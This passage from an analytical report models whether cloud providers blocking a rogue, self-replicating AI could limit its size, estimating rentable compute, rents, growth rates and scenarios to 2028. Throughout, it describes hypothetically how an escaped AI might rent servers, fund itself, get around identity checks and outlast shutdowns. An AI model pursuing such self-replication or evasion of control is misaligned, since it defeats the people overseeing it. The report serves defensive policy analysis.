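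The figures could also be too low, since they cover only what comes free within a month. An AI that kept renting as other customers' contracts ended could eventually hold more, up to the whole residual capacity of 400,000 H100e at 95% coverage. If some members of the blockade failed to keep the AI out, it could rent from them too.

For large training runs, the size of the biggest cluster matters more than total capacity. By SemiAnalysis's count, the providers outside a 95% blockade would hold at most about 3,200 H100e each on average. If a tenth of that is free, a typical provider could offer 320 H100e, about a ninth of what it would take to repeat V4 Pro's training in three months. A larger provider could offer more, so the blockade's organisers would need to know about any provider with a few thousand connected chips.

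### When money runs out first

An AI with $1 million a month could rent 34 servers and run about 1,600 agents. Even a 99% blockade in a tight market would leave 200 servers, so the AI could still rent 34 unless the blockade raised the price. Supply would limit this AI in that market only if the blockade covered more than 99.8% of servers.

At 48 agents per server, each agent costs $600 a month, or 83 cents an hour. People pay far more than that for an hour of skilled work, but a rogue AI selling legal work might not be able to charge those rates. Anyone can download V4 Pro, so the AI would compete with businesses that run the same model, often more cheaply.

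SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running V4 Pro at $0.30 per million tokens, which implies that a B200 costs a hyperscaler about $1.73 an hour. The market index that SemiAnalysis publishes had a B200 at $3.68 in April 2026. At that rent, the same tokens would cost the AI more than twice as much:

$3.68 ÷ (1,599 × 3,600 seconds) = $0.64 per million tokens

Crime could pay better, but it would also create victims and give investigators a reason to look for the AI.

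Profit also determines how fast the AI can grow. Suppose it starts with one server and spends all its profit on renting more. If its monthly profit is a fraction *m* of its rent, the time it takes to reach 5,000 servers is:

months = ln 5,000 ÷ ln(1 + *m*)

An AI reaches that point in about a year if it earns twice its rent, but needs more than seven years if it earns 10% more than its rent.

A blockade could therefore slow growth by raising prices long before the AI ran out of hosts. If the AI's agents earned twice the normal rent but the remaining hosts charged 80% above it, *m* would fall from 100% to 11%, and growth that took a year would take almost seven. Hosts could charge that much only if they knew who their customer was and had few competitors left.

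### What the published scenarios assume

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the threat of "rogue replication" in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, breaks rogue replication down into earning money, getting computing power, installing copies and adapting to obstacles. It concludes that once an AI can do all of this reliably, measures such as shutting down servers become ineffective.

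That conclusion is too strong. Shutting down a server stops every copy running on it, so the AI survives only if it can replace the copies it loses. How quickly it can do that depends on how much money it has and how much capacity it can still rent, and a blockade reduces that capacity.

Sceptics have mostly doubted whether AI systems can replicate autonomously at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites METR's estimate that GPT-5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The paper puts the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take weeks. It also cites tests in which models could not reliably set up working copies of themselves.

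Models have improved since this evidence was collected. By May 2026, METR estimated that the best model it had tested had a time horizon of 16 hours or more. Small open models had also installed working copies of themselves on other machines, in a test with deliberately weak security. Sixteen hours is still well short of weeks, but the gap has narrowed a lot in under a year.

Two leading AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* recounts that Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. These changes are weak evidence that the companies think large-scale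 replication is unlikely, because they may consider other risks more urgent.

The most detailed numbers come from a speculative forecast, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, in which Ånestrand (2025) imagined about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and a million in early 2027. Most of them earn money to rent more computing power. Nothing like this had happened by the end of 2026, but the scenario is still useful for checking whether that many AIs could find enough chips.

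If 100,000 agents share copies of V4 Pro, they need about 16,700 H100e. A 95% blockade leaves more than that in the central case, but a 99% blockade leaves slightly less even in a slack market. A million agents would need 167,000 H100e, more than twice what a 95% blockade leaves in a slack market. If each of the 100,000 agents needed its own copy, they would need 800,000 H100e, twice the entire capacity outside a 95% blockade.

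Ånestrand agrees that training is the hardest part, and the rogue AIs in his scenario have only enough computing power for fine-tuning and better tools. He is less optimistic that providers would cooperate. A cloud provider in the scenario that recognises a rogue AI among its customers copies the model's weights and sells access to them instead of reporting it. Thorough identity checks come later and make it harder to rent computing power, but many of the AIs get around them. Many providers oppose the checks because they profit from the business.

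### Is a limit on size worth having?

Stopping an AI from running at all would take almost complete coverage. To leave less than one V4 Pro server available in a tight market, providers holding 99.995% of rentable capacity would have to refuse:

1 − 8 ÷ (8 million × 0.02) = 99.995%

A smaller model needs even less. A blockade is therefore useful only if limiting the AI's size is worthwhile.

The case against a partial blockade is that a few copies may be enough to do serious harm. A single server can run 48 agents day and night, which is a large team for planning a cyberattack or stealing data. Running that server would cost about $29,000 a month, far below the level of spending at which a blockade would limit the AI. The AI could also hijack machines, or pay for access to someone else's model when it needed help. Providers would spend time and money on the blockade, and some innocent customers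 would lose their accounts.

On the other hand, many kinds of harm grow with the number of agents. An AI with 240,000 agents could attack more targets, defraud more people and recover from more shutdowns than one with 1,600. A smaller population also gives investigators a better chance of closing accounts faster than the AI can open new ones. Each major cloud that joins the blockade leaves investigators fewer places to search for a large group of agents.

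The strongest argument for a blockade is probably that it would delay an escaped AI. Developers and security teams could use even a few months to repair the weaknesses the AI was exploiting and learn how to recognise its accounts. Without large clusters, the AI would also find it much harder to train a more capable successor during that time. Unless small-scale improvements turn out to be very powerful, the AI would fall behind the models available to the people trying to stop it.

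The limit seems worth having against an AI that is earning well and growing, but it would do little against one that stays small. In the central case, raising coverage from 95% to 99% would mean recruiting hundreds more firms, and it would reduce the number of agents only if the AI could spend more than $29 million a month. In a tight market, that threshold falls to about $6 million. Against a poorer AI, the organisers would gain more from finding and closing its existing accounts than from recruiting the last few hundred firms.

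## How fast is a blockade's coverage eroding?

A blockade's coverage is probably eroding slowly, if at all. But the amount of compute outside the blockade is growing quickly, because the world's stock of accelerators doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a blockade that kept its coverage at 95% would leave 16 times as much compute outside it at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025.

The largest owners' share, the number of providers and total compute can move in different directions. All three have risen since early 2024, although the largest owners' share may have fallen slightly in 2026. Italicized figures in the table are calculated from growth rates.

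| Quarter | Five hyperscalers' share of all compute | GPU clouds SemiAnalysis tracked | Neocloud revenue | World stock, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 63% | – | – | *3–4 million* |
| Q4 2024 | – | 124 | *$2.8 billion* | *7 million* |
| Q1 2025 | – | 169 | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | – | – | over $5 billion | – |
| Q4 2025 | 71% | 209 | $9 billion | 20 million |
| Q3 2026 | – | 323 | – | *40 million* |

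### The hyperscalers' share

The hyperscalers' share of compute rose from 63% to 71% in Epoch AI's data, while everyone else's fell from 37% to 29%. Everyone else's compute still grew four- to fivefold, to about 5.8 million H100e, because the total grew so quickly.

The hyperscalers' share may already have peaked. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 22% in the quarter to January 2026, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia attributed most of that growth to customers other than the hyperscalers. The same pattern appears in the quarter to October 2026, when spending by the other customers rose by 195%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other customers' share of data-centre revenue can be worked out for both years:

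October 2025 quarter: $16.1 billion ÷ $51.2 billion = 31%

October 2026 quarter: $47.5 billion ÷ $107.6 billion = 44%

The hyperscale share fell from 69% to 56%. The decline is more reliable than the exact percentages, because Nvidia's hyperscale category seems broader than Epoch's five companies, which accounted for about 60% or less of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

A rough calculation shows what this could do to ownership. Suppose the stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100e during 2026 and Nvidia supplies two-thirds of the new chips. If hyperscalers take 56% of Nvidia's chips and 80% of everyone else's, they get 64% of the new capacity:

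(71% × 20 million + 64% × 30 million) ÷ 50 million = 67%

That would reverse half of the rise since early 2024. It would not necessarily make a blockade harder to organise, because some of the fastest-growing owners outside the five are large and easy to find. For example, The Daily Upside reports that SpaceX's AI unit increased its revenue ninefold in a year. Adding SpaceX to the blockade would take one more agreement.

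### The number of providers

SemiAnalysis's list grew from 124 providers in October 2024 to 323 in September 2026, or about 60% a year. It gained about five providers a month between March and November 2025 and almost 11 a month after that.

The March 2025 figure is uncertain because Blocks and Files counted 131 companies, while Nanos and colleagues later gave the number as 169. The original article by Patel and colleagues mentions only "more than 100" providers and shows the whole market in an image. That image also included brokers, platforms, management software and clusters run by venture capital firms, so the two counts may have treated these groups differently, though nobody has confirmed this. The choice of count affects how much of the growth since 2024 came before March 2025 and how much came after, but not the total.

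A longer list of providers does not always mean more places for a rogue AI to rent GPUs. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) added several providers in April, including SK Telecom, ByteDance's BytePlus and the Korean marketplace Vessl. It also reviewed Core42, which does not let customers from outside the United Arab Emirates rent GPUs at its sites there. Moonlite, another addition, operates its own capacity but also resells capacity.

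The stock of chips is growing by about 150% a year and the number of providers by about 60%. If rentable capacity is growing as fast as the stock, the average provider gets about 55% bigger each year. An organiser who leaves out the same number of average-sized firms every year would therefore leave out more compute each time.

### What neocloud revenue adds

Neocloud revenue passed $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, up 205% in a year, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025). It reached $9 billion in the fourth quarter, up 223%, according to the firm's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026).

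Synergy's totals are a poor measure of GPU rental. In its 2025 release, Synergy counted OpenAI as the largest neocloud and included its revenue from chatbot subscriptions. In the 2026 release, Synergy describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a distinct category, but it is unclear whether the total still includes them. Including them would help explain why Synergy's total for 2025 was about five times CoreWeave's revenue.

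Synergy has not published a comparable total for 2026, but the largest firms' accounts show that growth continued. Asianet Newsable reports that third-quarter revenue rose by 168% at CoreWeave and 571% at Nebius. Their combined revenue was $4.6 billion, about three times as much as a year earlier. Nebius's revenue grew from about a ninth of CoreWeave's to more than a quarter.

Nine neoclouds were among the world's 40 largest cloud providers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion* (2026). Their growth need not reduce coverage, since any serious blockade would include them. Revenue data provide almost no information about the hundreds of smaller firms that would determine whether coverage reached 95% or 99%.

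### The residual grows with the market

At constant coverage, residual capacity grows at the same rate as rentable capacity. If coverage changes too, the two effects multiply:

growth in residual = growth in rentable capacity × change in the uncovered share

Doubling every nine months means growing 2.5-fold in a year, and Nvidia's sales suggest that this is about right for 2026. The world's stock of computing capacity tripled in 2025, as companies added about 13 million H100e. According to Nvidia (2026), its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 117% higher than a year earlier, and the company reported 110% growth for the following quarter. If shipments of capacity also doubled in 2026, the stock would reach about 46 million H100e by the end of the year, 2.3 times its level a year earlier. If shipments tripled, as they nearly did in 2025, it would reach 59 million.

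Construction plans suggest that capacity could keep doubling every nine months through 2027. The Daily Upside reports that SemiAnalysis expects 51 gigawatts of new capacity outside China that year, and that builders have started on three-quarters of the projects behind that figure. At about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, those 51 gigawatts and the roughly 25 expected in 2026 could hold around 90 million H100e. Adding them to the 16 million running at the end of 2025 would increase capacity 6.7-fold in two years, slightly more than the 6.3-fold increase from doubling every nine months. This estimate is high because some of the new buildings will hold other equipment.

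To keep the amount of uncovered capacity from growing, the blockade's organisers would have to halve its share of the total every nine months. Starting from 95% coverage at the end of 2025, they would need 97.5% by autumn 2026 and 99.7% by the end of 2028.

The number of firms this would take depends on how provider sizes fall towards the bottom of the market. If each halving took another 58 firms, as in the more optimistic of the earlier extrapolations, the blockade would need about 320 firms by the end of 2028. If each halving took 3.2 times as many firms as the last, it would need about 9,000. The longest public list has only 588 operators, so recruitment could not keep up in that case.

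### Each agent may need less compute

Developers keep finding ways to do the same work with smaller models or fewer chips. An agent as capable as today's best freely downloadable models may therefore need much less compute by 2028.

The rate is uncertain because different measures produce very different results. Better memory and links made the average H100e about 1.8 times as useful for running agents in a year, according to Epoch's index. A single software technique tripled the speed at which Kimi K3 served each user, though the same chips couldn't necessarily serve three times as many agents. Neither figure includes the gain from replacing a large model with an equally capable smaller one.

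This trend helps a poor AI as well as a rich one. At the rents assumed earlier, $1 million a month pays for about 1,600 agents. If each agent needed an eighth of the compute, the same money would pay for about 13,000, and the AI could still rent the chips for them under a 95% blockade.

However, counting agents of fixed ability overstates how much the danger is growing. Defenders will have better models too, so 13,000 agents with today's abilities would probably be less threatening in 2028 than they would be now.

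### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

The scenarios start from the central estimate for the end of 2025. They assume that half of all running chips remain rentable, that a newcomer can get a tenth of the residual within a month, and that rents per H100e stay the same. The changes in coverage and in compute per agent are also assumptions, chosen to show a plausible range.

| | End of 2025 | Slow | Central | Fast |
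|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for capacity to double | – | 18 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Rentable H100e | 8 million | 32 million | 128 million | 128 million |
| Coverage | 95% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Residual H100e | 400,000 | 960,000 | 6.4 million | 12.8 million |
| Obtainable H100e | 40,000 | 96,000 | 640,000 | 1.3 million |
| Fall in compute per agent | – | 2-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Agents that could run | 240,000 | 1.2 million | 31 million | 490 million |
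| Monthly rent for all of it | $144 million | $350 million | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion |

In the slow scenario, mergers raise coverage slightly, and the compute each agent needs halves over three years. In the fast scenario, new hosts outside the blockade double the uncovered share, and the compute each agent needs falls by three quarters every year.

Growth in total capacity has the largest effect on how much compute lies outside the blockade. It multiplies that amount by 16 in the central scenario, whereas a fall in coverage from 95% to 90% only doubles it. The number of providers matters mainly because it determines how much work it takes to hold coverage steady. Compute per agent is the least certain input and accounts for most of the difference in agent numbers between the slow and fast scenarios.

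The last row shows how much weaker the blockade's limit on size could become. At the end of 2025, a 95% blockade would have limited an AI spending more than $144 million a month. In the central scenario, that threshold would rise to $2.3 billion a month. Even with 99% coverage, it would be about $460 million a month.

The range is wide partly because forecasts for this market have proved wrong. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues expected H100 rents to keep falling and calculated that an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 an hour to compete with a newer GB200 at $2.20. A year later, the contract price of an H100 was $2.35 an hour.

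### What could slow or reverse it

Mergers would reduce the number of firms and could raise coverage. SemiAnalysis's April update describes one, in which the investment firm Brookfield bought the neocloud Ori and made it part of a new company, Radiant. John Lovelock, chief forecaster at Gartner, told CNBC that nearly every AI market his firm tracks would probably shrink to two main companies, The Daily Upside reports. But even if mergers raised coverage from 95% to 99%, which would cut the residual to a fifth, growth at the current rate would cancel the gain in about 21 months:

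9 months × log₂ 5 = 21 months

A shortage could have an equally large effect much sooner. If the available share of the long tail's capacity fell from 10% to 2%, a newcomer could rent only a fifth as much. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2026 that GPU supply had "gone to zero", so some of this protection may already exist. It would disappear if supply caught up with demand.

AI laboratories are also reserving more capacity. CoreWeave's order backlog had climbed to $133 billion when it reported its third-quarter results, according to Asianet Newsable. But the laboratories rent mostly from large firms that would be in the blockade anyway, so they would have to rent much more from small hosts to shrink the residual.

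Only slower construction would address the main cause. Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses because it lacks the power and other equipment to install them, according to a Business Insider report cited by The Daily Upside. CoreWeave aims for more than 8 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 1.5 in August 2026, Asianet Newsable reports. At that rate its power capacity would grow only about 50% a year, although newer chips will do more with each megawatt. Neoclouds also depend on Nvidia for money. Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave, announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius and has an option to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN, according to Asianet Newsable.

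Nvidia's plans show no slowdown yet. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after October 2026, and its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, secwatch.observer reports. If capacity took 18 months to double instead of nine, the residual at the end of 2028 would be a quarter of the central figure, but still four times its level at the end of 2025.
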